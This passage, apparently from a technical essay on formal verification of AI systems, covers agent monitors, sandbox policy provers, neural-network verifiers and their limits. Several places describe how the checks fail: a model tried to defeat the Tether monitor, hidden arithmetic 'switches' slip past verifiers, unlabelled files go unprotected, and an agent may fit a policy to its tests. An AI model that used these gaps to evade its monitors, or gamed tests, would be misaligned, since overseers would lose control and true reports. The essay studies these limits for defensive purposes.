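The perfect score covers only the 344 attacks, which exclude runs with background processes or database queries. Tether can block these operations but not follow them in detail. The researchers also refined the rules using runs from the benchmarks, so Tether may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Attacks are rare in practice, so even a low rate of false alarms can stop many more harmless runs than attacks. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a rate of 4.7% would stop about 47 harmless runs for every attack. Sistla and colleagues give no running times, though they mention that tracing slowed their experiments.

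When the tools are known in advance, enforcing rules can have little effect on how many tasks agents complete. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker, proved correct in Lean, that small models used on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. When the checker also returned feedback on refused calls, the share of tasks completed did not change significantly. The checker can also search for a similar call that the rules permit and prove that it is permitted.

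### Proving that a change allows nothing new

An agent that works for days will need permissions it lacks. When OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, refuses a request, the agent can draft a narrow change to its network rules. A developer then approves or rejects the draft from outside the sandbox, as NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains. But Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, warns that reviewing permissions this way breaks down at the scale of agents. To address this, NVIDIA uses a policy prover, which hands part of the review to Z3, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true.

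The prover treats each version of the policy as a formula about a request x, which has a host, a method, a path and so on. The question for the solver is whether any x satisfies

new(x) ∧ ¬old(x)

A solver can check whether the new policy allows anything that the old one refused and, if it does, return an example.

Suppose the old policy lets the agent send GET requests, which only read data, to any path on a code-hosting site that starts with /acme/. An edited policy allows GET only for paths that start with /acme/docs/. A newly allowed request would need a path that starts with /acme/docs/ but not with /acme/, which is impossible, so the edit is safe to accept. A second edit allows every method for paths that start with /acme/docs/. This edit also covers fewer paths than the old policy, but the solver finds a counterexample, such as a POST request to /acme/docs/intro, which shows the developer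 that the edit would let the agent write to the site as well as read from it.

There are infinitely many possible paths, so no set of sample requests can test them all. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) also cites the limits of testing as a reason to use its Z3-based checker, since an AI agent that writes a policy may fit it to the existing tests and get other requests wrong.

*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) reports that NVIDIA is adopting Cedar, a language for permission policies, partly because comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, which means a program can always work out the answer. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes its Cedar analysis as sound and complete, meaning it neither misses violations nor reports false ones.

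If neither policy depends on past actions, every sequence of requests that the new policy allows was also possible under the old one. But the comparison doesn't show that the old policy was good. NVIDIA describes its prover as checking whether "modeled permissions stay within operator-defined boundaries", so operators still have to choose the boundaries, and the proof covers only the features of a request that the model includes.

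### Beyond the proven rules

All these guarantees cover actions, but an agent can also do harm with what it writes. CaMeL does not inspect the model's final answer, as Tallam and Miller point out, so a summary may repeat a document's false statement to someone who then acts on it. They suggest scanning answers with another model, but that would bring back the error rates that enforced rules are supposed to avoid.

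Permitted calls can also be harmful. A coding agent has to be able to edit code, and no label distinguishes a good edit from a malicious one. Sistla and colleagues found that, among the other runs they could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgment about the content. They conclude that no formal monitor could handle these runs.

If the policy contains a mistake, the guarantee does too. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, files are Public unless a rule gives them another label, so a private file that nobody listed is unprotected even though all seven theorems are true. Proving such properties does help with rules that interact badly, because seven short statements are easier to review than 24 rules with long lists of exceptions. Good rules still take a long time to write. According to Sistla and colleagues, practical policies for SELinux, a Linux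 security system, took about five years. CaMeL's creators, quoted by Willison, acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the rules, and that people who must constantly approve actions may stop reading the requests.

A guarantee about information flow also depends on what counts as a flow. Fides, the planner presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tracks labels for secrecy and trust much as Tether does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that Fides's secrecy guarantee covers data that moves from one place to another but not the influence of data on which steps the program takes, so it is weaker than noninterference. Establishing noninterference requires comparing what would happen with different secrets, and a monitor observes only one run.

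Tether's largest gap is between real events and labels. If the translation misses a copy, a file keeps the wrong label, and the monitor correctly applies its rules to a false record. *PerMIT* (2026), which has Lean proofs about an agent's memory, states the general limit that checking a proof certifies statements about the model, "not the correspondence between that model and a deployed harness".

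To test this correspondence, Sistla and colleagues generated random chains of file operations, ran them with real commands, and compared the resulting labels and decisions with the correct ones. They also had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash try to defeat the system on ten tasks. Gemini succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps that the tests revealed. The evidence for this part of Tether therefore comes from testing, as with the cart's 1,000 clean runs, even though the monitor that relies on it has a proof.

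## Proving properties of the network itself

A shield keeps the cart safe whatever its network computes, but it has to run beside the network for as long as the cart is in service. If someone proves that the network always brakes in time, the cart doesn't need a shield. The cart's safety proof assumed, without proving it, that the network outputs 0 at every gap up to 2.2 m. A program can check this by trying every case when there are two rounded inputs, but with more inputs, or without rounding, a verifier has to analyze whole ranges of inputs at once.

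### Intervals, lines and splits

Hidden units very often use the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose that x lies between −1 and 1, and that the claim to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each unit from the ranges of the units before it. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. In fact y can't reach 2, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but the ranges don't record that both hidden units depend on the same x. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such failures "stupid mistakes", though it adds that these methods work well in practice.

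Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so y never exceeds 1, which is also its true maximum.

Linear bound propagation keeps more information, because it bounds each unit by straight lines instead of constants. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. Therefore

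y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the claim follows without a split. In general, if z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1.

Lines can also be too weak. Consider the tent-shaped function

t = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The function t rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove that t ≤ 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. The upper line for the first unit is (x + 1)/2. The second unit is subtracted, so the bound uses its lower line, whose slope α the verifier can choose. With α = 0, the bound on t is 1, no better than intervals give. The best choice, α = 1/4, lowers the bound to 0.75, which is still too high to prove the claim. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 proves it. Below 0.5, the second unit is 0, so t equals ReLU(x) and is at most 0.5. Above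 0.5, both units are positive, so t = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5.

According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the best verifiers combine linear bounds with a systematic way of splitting called branch-and-bound:

1. Search for a counterexample, usually by following the network's gradient towards a violation. If the search finds one, the property is false.
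2. Compute bounds for the whole range of inputs, adjusting the slopes to tighten them. If the bounds are good enough, the property is true.
3. Otherwise split the problem in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by treating separately the cases where one unit's input is positive and where it is negative.
4. Repeat for each part until the bounds prove the property everywhere or a counterexample turns up.

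Once every unit is fixed as positive or negative, the network is a linear function, and a standard algorithm can find its exact maximum. Splitting on units therefore always ends, at least with exact arithmetic, so the method is complete. The cart's network has 64 hidden units, which allow 2⁶⁴ (about 2 × 10¹⁹) combinations of signs, but with only two inputs, at most about 280,000 of them can occur. Most of those don't need to be checked separately, because many units keep the same sign throughout the region in question. If the cart's software treats a negative output as 0, the verifier only has to show that the output is never positive for gaps up to 2.2 m and speeds up to 2 m/s.

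### Solvers, and the aircraft networks again

Another approach is to turn the question into constraints and pass them to a general-purpose solver. A unit y = ReLU(z), with z between l and u, becomes four inequalities and a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, these constraints force y to equal z, and if a is 0, they force y to be 0. The solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints but violate the property, and if there are none, the property holds.

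Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced in 2017, extended the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear constraints. It let some units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repaired them one at a time, and split a unit into two cases only when repairs kept failing. This avoided most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases in an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 hidden units. The original checks of these networks still took between seconds and days, and some never finished, according to Ladner and colleagues.

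The same checks are now a routine test for verifiers. The 2026 competition included 186 of them, which applied the original ten properties to various networks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three verifiers settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. PyRAT, which came third overall, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. Some newer tools still use solver techniques. NeuralSAT, for example, uses each contradiction to identify combinations of positive and negative units that it can skip later.

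### What verifiers can settle in 2026

Eleven teams entered the 2026 neural network verification competition, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and none of its answers in the main track counted as wrong. Claude, mostly Opus 4.8, wrote Vibecheck's code over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University. A deliberately simple entry that only searched for counterexamples and computed linear bounds, without splitting, settled 46%.

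The table gives the winner's results on some of the problem sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with its stability certificate | 275 | The drone's motion is stable | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Limits on advice in given situations | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small changes to an image | 123 of 200 |
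| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the transformers, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units with a fixed sign. The transformers use softmax and multiply variable quantities together, and straight lines bound these operations less tightly than they bound ReLU. The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. For the transformers, the organisers left out images that an older method could verify easily and images with known counterexamples. A success rate of 94% therefore doesn't mean that a verifier will succeed on 94% of the networks engineers want to verify.

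Most of the image properties concern local robustness. For a given picture of a stop sign, the property might be that the label stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. A proof covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look like the original. It doesn't cover a picture of the same sign in the rain, and nobody has a formula for the set of all pictures of stop signs. A camera-guided cart would have the same difficulty, because nobody has a formula for "every picture of a wall less than 2.2 m away" either.

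One way around this is to have another network generate the pictures. Researchers joined an image generator to the controller of an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The combined network's only inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the scene. A verifier can then cover every position in a range. Nine tools settled all 60 problems in this set. But the proof covers the generator's pictures, which may differ from what a real camera records.

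Training a network to be easy to verify reduces its accuracy. One such classifier labelled 83.5% of a standard set of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the correct label was robust to changes of up to 2, on the same scale, for only 66.0% of the images. A similar network labelled 57.2% correctly, and its correct labels were proven robust to changes of up to 8 for 35.5% of the images. In the first case, 6.6% of the proof attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds, so the network may be somewhat more robust than the proofs establish.

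Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers counted one of α,β-CROWN's answers as wrong, along with 94 of NeuralSAT's and 955 from an unfinished newcomer, Agate, which had a late bug in the code that reports counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false claim of proof is much harder to detect, and on some problem sets it would go unnoticed. ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Nobody has found a counterexample to any of the 200 properties, so a program that always answered "proved" would have earned the same perfect score. Other problem sets guard against this by including hidden counterexamples that the usual search misses. The organisers eventually want each verifier to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check,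 so that nobody has to trust the verifier itself.

### A network in a loop with its environment

The competition's ordinary problems concern a single use of the network. Proving that the cart never hits the wall requires tracking how the network's choices and the cart's motion affect each other at every step.

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states forward in time. Suppose the gap is between 3.00 and 3.10 m, and a verifier has shown that the network then chooses a speed between 1.9 and 2.0 m/s. After 0.1 s the gap is between 2.80 and 2.91 m. The verifier then bounds the network's choices for this new set and repeats the calculation. If no set contains a collision, the cart is safe for the period the calculation covers. But the range of gaps has grown from 10 to 11 cm in one step, and at this rate it would reach 20 cm after ten steps. Part of the growth can be an artefact of the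 calculation, which may pair the smallest gap with the highest speed even if the network would never choose that speed there. Over long periods the sets can become too large to prove that the cart is safe.

A certificate, such as the barrier function h from the discussion of shields, avoids the long calculation. One only has to check that a single step from any state with h ≥ 0 leads to another such state. The certificate can itself be a learned network. In the competition's set of such problems, engineers combined the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate into one large network, so that an ordinary verifier could check the one-step condition over the whole range of states. The systems had two to six state variables. Of twelve certificates, α,β-CROWN proved six and found counterexamples to the other six.

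The drone in the table has a stability certificate, a quantity that must fall as the drone moves. To keep the problem simple enough for verifiers, the drone's designers replaced the physics of flight with a small network trained to imitate it. The proof therefore applies to a drone that moves as the network predicts, and whether it holds for a real drone depends on how closely the network matches the physics.

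When outcomes depend on chance, the aim may be to calculate an event's probability instead of ruling the event out. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) studied a learned policy that orders platelets, which keep for about five days, for a blood bank. The environment model gives the probability of each level of demand, and a state consists of the day of the week, pending orders and the number of units of each age. The software starts from the initial state, runs the network to get its order, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. Leaving out states that the policy never reaches saves a great deal of memory. The network's choice is fixed in each remaining state, so a standard program can calculate the probability of any event.

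The policy ran out of platelets within 200 steps with a probability of 2.9%, and filled its storage with a probability of 1.1%. The software calculated these probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so rare combinations of events are weighted by their actual probability in the model. The same method can test changes to the policy without retraining it. For example, replacing some fairly large orders with smaller ones barely altered either probability. The network's internal complexity doesn't limit the method, because the software only runs the network. The limit is the number of reachable states, which would be far too large for a policy that reads camera images or text.

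### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN don't use any understanding of what a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether such understanding makes proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but takes roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

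The researchers studied the weights and worked out how the networks find the largest number. A transformer combines its inputs in proportions called attention. In these networks, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower number, and the network copies the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

This allows a proof that needs much less computation. Consider the input 17, 5, 40, 23, where the answer is 40. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 17 and 5 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the network is right about simpler inputs such as 17, 17, 40, 23 and 5, 5, 40, 23, it is right about the mixture, so the proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, some four million times fewer than running every case, and guarantees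 an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The saving grows with the length of the input. For ten numbers there would be 10¹⁸ cases to run, whereas the number of operations in this proof grows only with the square of the length.

Even shorter proofs, of about 2²¹ operations, replaced parts of the network with simple approximations based on the researchers' understanding of it. The best of these guaranteed an accuracy of only about 70%. Each approximation leaves a small error, and a proof must assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. For example, if a network has 100 errors of up to 0.01 each, the worst case is a total error of 1, although independent random errors of that size would typically add up to about 0.1. For some combinations of approximations, the guaranteed accuracy fell to almost zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such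 errors cancel, and suggest that later work might settle for estimates of the typical case instead of proofs.

Later work has mostly used the method to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) reports that a more faithful explanation of a network gives a tighter bound, and a simpler one gives a proof that takes less computation. The paper also credits Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) with developing the approach. The method helps researchers test their understanding, but it is limited as a safety guarantee because an average accuracy of 95.3% doesn't rule out an error on any particular input.

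### The distance to large language models

The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have one layer and lack many of the components of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. The researchers let every number in these lists vary by up to 0.002 and asked whether the model's most likely next token could change. For 45 of 50 inputs, they found that none of the 19 next most likely tokens could overtake it. When they considered the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they could rule out a change for only 20 of the 50 inputs.

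The guarantee covers no prompt that a user could type except the original, because variations of this size are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The calculation across several layers also relies on an error estimate from samples, which the researchers doubled to be safe. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, but this is evidence from testing, not proof. On a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, answering a narrower question about a single layer took around 45 minutes per input.

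Today's leading language models are thousands of times larger than GPT-2 small and read very long texts. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), which improves the bounds on one step inside a transformer, observes that guarantees for large language models concern filters around the model, statistics over a distribution of prompts, or rules that a monitor enforces on the model's actions, among other things. None of them bounds the worst case of the network's own computation. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes relating kinds of transformer to simpler machines that mathematicians understand well. That could establish what an architecture can and can't compute, but people also need to know what a particular set of trained weights does.

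Faster verifiers would close only part of the gap, because a verifier needs a precisely stated property to check. The aircraft networks have properties that can be written in two lines, but nobody has written down a property that means "gives no harmful advice". For the foreseeable future, proofs about a network's own computation will probably matter most for small controllers, and large models will have to rely on external checks.

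### How hard verification is in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved, by translating a logic puzzle into a network, that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a simple property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class.

The puzzle, called 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only when a and c are false and b is true. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice of true and false. The network's first output adds up one such unit per clause, so it is 0 exactly when every clause holds. Since an input could also be a fraction like 0.3, which has no meaning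 in the puzzle, the second output adds up the tent function t for every input. This function is 0 at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so the second output is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1.

The property "the two outputs are never both 0" is now true exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast verifier for all networks would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and through them every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. NP-completeness describes the difficulty of the worst cases, not typical ones. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built in nearly this way from random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them.

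Whether a property holds is at least decidable for a fixed ReLU network and a bounded range of inputs, because branch-and-bound always terminates. It is also decidable for a language model with a limited input length, because there are finitely many possible texts, though far too many to try.

### Agents that run other programs

An agent can run a network many times, store notes, and write and run programs, with no fixed limit on how long it continues. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) cites a proof by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues that softmax transformers are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation if they have unlimited time and memory.

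Verification of such systems has limits that no faster computer can overcome. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to essentially every property of what programs do. Suppose that a cart's software first runs a program P and then drives the cart into the wall once P finishes. The cart is safe if and only if P never finishes. A verifier that gave the right answer for every such cart could therefore decide, for every program, whether it stops, which Turing proved impossible.

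Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They reason that a superintelligent system would be general enough to run any program. Guaranteeing that it does no harm would then require a procedure that decides whether any given program does harm, and no such procedure can exist.

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) disagreed in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They point out that Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, whereas engineers need an answer about one program, which they can write to make the answer easy to find. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply by assuming that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs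 unpredictably, and the CSER researchers answer that its designers could build it not to.

CSER is right about the logic. A verifier may also answer "unknown", and people can refuse to deploy anything that gets this answer. That restriction would limit coding agents, which are useful largely because they write and run new programs. But designers don't always have to predict what those programs will do, since a shield stops the cart before it reaches the wall whether or not P ever finishes. For harms that no shield can intercept, designers would have to predict the agent's behaviour, and CSER concedes that a complex program's consequences may be unpredictable in practice.

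Particular programs can defeat a verifier too. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, construct one for any verifier A that never makes a false claim about whether programs always stop. The program, G, takes as input another program P and a record of A's calculations. It works as follows:

- If the record is a genuine run in which A certifies that P always stops, G runs P on the same input and then returns a different answer from P's.
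- Otherwise G stops immediately.

G always stops, because it runs P only if A has certified P, and A is never wrong. Anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A can't certify G. If it did, someone could give G its own code and the record of that certification. G would then have to return an answer different from the one it returns, which is a contradiction.

Although G has no engineering use, its construction shows that a sound verifier for all programs is always incomplete, however intelligent it is. A second verifier that takes A's accuracy as an axiom can certify G, but another program then defeats the second verifier. So the construction doesn't give people a power that machines lack, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that it does.

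### Does every safe system have a proof of safety?

Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably Safe Systems* with Max Tegmark, has argued that if a system is safe, there must be a proof that it is. He bases this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation, real or imaginary, where a set of axioms holds can be proved from those axioms. But a system can be safe in the real world without being safe in all of those situations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a proof of its safety exists.

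Suppose the axioms state that the cart's brakes deliver at least 0.8 m/s² and that it starts to brake at 2.2 m. The real brakes deliver 1 m/s², so the real cart never hits the wall. But a cart whose brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s² also fits the axioms, and it can crash. Since the safety claim is false in that model, it can't be proved from the axioms, even though the real cart is safe. An engineer can fix this by measuring the brakes and adding the result as an axiom. The completeness theorem can't provide that measurement or guarantee that it will still be correct next week.

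In other cases, adding facts to the axioms still leaves some safe controllers that can't be proved safe. Suppose a controller with unlimited memory keeps the cart parked while it goes through every possible proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and drives into the wall if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1. The axioms are consistent, so there is no such proof and the cart never moves. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, these axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that this cart is safe. They also have strange models with infinitely large "numbers", and in some of these the search succeeds after infinitely many steps. No real cart could take that many steps, but the axioms don't rule them out. Stronger axioms can prove this cart safe, but they can't prove the safety of a similar cart that searches for a contradiction in the stronger axioms.

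Every set of true axioms that a program can list has this problem. Suppose that every safe program could be proved safe from such a set. To find out whether a program is safe, one could then run it while listing all the proofs. Eventually, either the program would do something unsafe or a proof of its safety would appear. This procedure would decide safety for every program, which Turing's result rules out. Some safe programs therefore cannot be proved safe from those axioms.

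Omohundro's claim holds for many of the systems engineers care about. If a fixed ReLU network has a property on a bounded range of inputs, branch-and-bound will eventually prove it, and the list of cases it checked is the proof. The same is true of a machine with finitely many states in a fully specified environment. But finding or storing the proof may be impossible in practice.

Omohundro also makes a stronger, practical argument. Complex systems are rarely safe by accident, so people who have made one safe usually have a reason to think so, and they can try to turn that reason into a proof. This is good advice for designers of bridges or operating systems, and it favours designs that are easy to verify. It applies less well to a trained network, because nobody chose its weights for a reason that could be developed into a proof. Gross and colleagues had to work out afterwards how a network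 that only picks the largest of four numbers does so, and the accuracy their shortest proofs guaranteed was still nearly a third below the network's actual accuracy.

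## From a proof to the machine that runs

Suppose a verifier has proved that the cart's network outputs 0 at every gap up to 2.2 m. The theorem is about a function on the real numbers, but the cart runs a file of rounded weights through several layers of software, on a chip that stores each weight as electric charge. People have found a different kind of failure in each layer between the theorem and the wheels.

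### Sums that depend on their order

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The common 64-bit format has 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, but only every second one just above that. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ therefore gives 2⁵³ again, because the computer has to round the result. The order of a sum then matters:

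(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both are 1. Each unit of a neural network adds up tens or thousands of products, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes together. On a graphics processor (GPU), which does many additions in parallel, the order can change between runs.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds cover the exact real-number result, and practically sound if they cover everything the deployed network can output. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. One example is the sum of 512 ones, followed by 2⁵³ and −2⁵³. A verifier that adds from left to right gets 512, then 2⁵³ + 512, then 512 again. No step needs rounding, so it reports that the output is exactly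 512. A chip that starts with 2⁵³ rounds away every 1 and ends with 0.

An attacker can turn such a sum into a hidden switch. Szász and colleagues built several of these switches into versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits, so that an unusual order of addition or number format makes it give wrong labels. On one GPU with one software library, one version labelled 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

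They then tried ten configurations of eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN. Every configuration missed both the switch made of 512 ones and a switch that responds to a number format other than the verifier's own. The switch with 512 ones did not go off in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried, so that particular danger is hypothetical, but a verifier described as sound should still have found the switch.

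Ordinary training doesn't produce weights like 2⁵³, and for an ordinary network the order of addition usually changes only the last few digits. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the damage. In any order, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) · η · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where η is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format. For 32 products no larger than 1, this comes to 0.00006. If a verifier shows that the cart's output stays below −0.01, and not merely that it never exceeds 0, errors of this size won't make the cart move unless later layers amplify them a great deal. The same formula would expose the switch. For the 512 ones it allows an error of about 1,026, so the verifier would have to report a range from −514 to 1,538, which includes the dangerous value 0.

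Szász and colleagues expect that a practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the deployment, though they don't propose such a verifier. If engineers fix the order of operations, the precision and the rounding, a verifier that follows the same steps gives valid bounds. Whole-number arithmetic also helps, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order as long as they don't overflow. Enumerating all rounded inputs, as Jia and Rinard did, avoids the problem too, provided the test runs on the type of chip used in the aircraft. In each case the guarantee applies to one build of the software on one kind of hardware, so an engineer who updates the mathematics library has to verify the network again.

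### Bugs at the edges of verified software

The software that runs a network can have bugs, and proofs about software also have limits. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate data across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

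They spent about eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none. Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. For example, Chapar's proof assumed that no message arrives twice, but the system sent its messages in a way that allows duplicates, which could make the data inconsistent. Three other bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the prover had crashed.

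Something similar happened in 2026 with lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents had proved correct in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing it, which means running it on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. The fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow, where a program writes past the end of its reserved memory, in Lean's runtime, which supports every compiled Lean program. According to sambowne and Spindler (2026), in *Formally Verified Code*, 105 million executions produced two bugs, both outside the verified code. That is an impressive record for the proof, but an attacker could still exploit bugs outside the verified code.

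More work can shrink the unverified part. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel that controls which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory, proved in 2009 that its C code met its specification. Users still had to trust the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, until the developers extended the proof to the machine code. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof still assumes that about 1,200 lines of start-up code and some handling of the processor's caches are correct, and that the hardware "works as advertised". The proof of confidentiality also excludes timing channels, as the developers explain elsewhere. These channels let a program work out a secret from how long an operation takes. *Isabelle/HOL* reports that the developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts.

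### Proofs that AI systems wrote in autumn 2026

Formal proofs for projects like seL4 took experts years to write, which ruled out the method for most software. In autumn 2026, AI agents wrote much longer proofs in a few weeks.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains how Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, turned existing fuzz tests into theorems. A fuzz test uses a small program, called an entry point, to pass arbitrary bytes to a library and see whether it crashes. For 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could never have covered all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, the part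 that accepts or rejects proofs, checked the proofs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the modelled conditions. The program runs on a RISC-V chip as a single thread, with all its library code in one file and a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model replaces Linux. The trusted base therefore includes the models of the chip and of Linux, as well as the wording of the theorems and Rocq's kernel. The proofs establish only that the program never crashes, so a decompressor that always returned the wrong file could still satisfy them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports one stronger result, a proof by Claude that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard.

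The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. OpenNET reports that trying to write them also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A failed proof attempt can show exactly which input causes trouble, so the attempt is useful for finding bugs even if the model is imperfect.

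Few people run the files that Claude verified. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's remark that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips, with a different standard C library. The routine that compares two strings has 14 instructions with 4 jumps in the RISC-V setting, but 316 instructions with 45 jumps in the version that Leip's team had to verify for its x86 processor. The team proved a security property for complete runs of one x86 program. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor matches the one in the team's test machine and that requests to Linux for memory never fail. The theorem also allows the program to crash while starting up.

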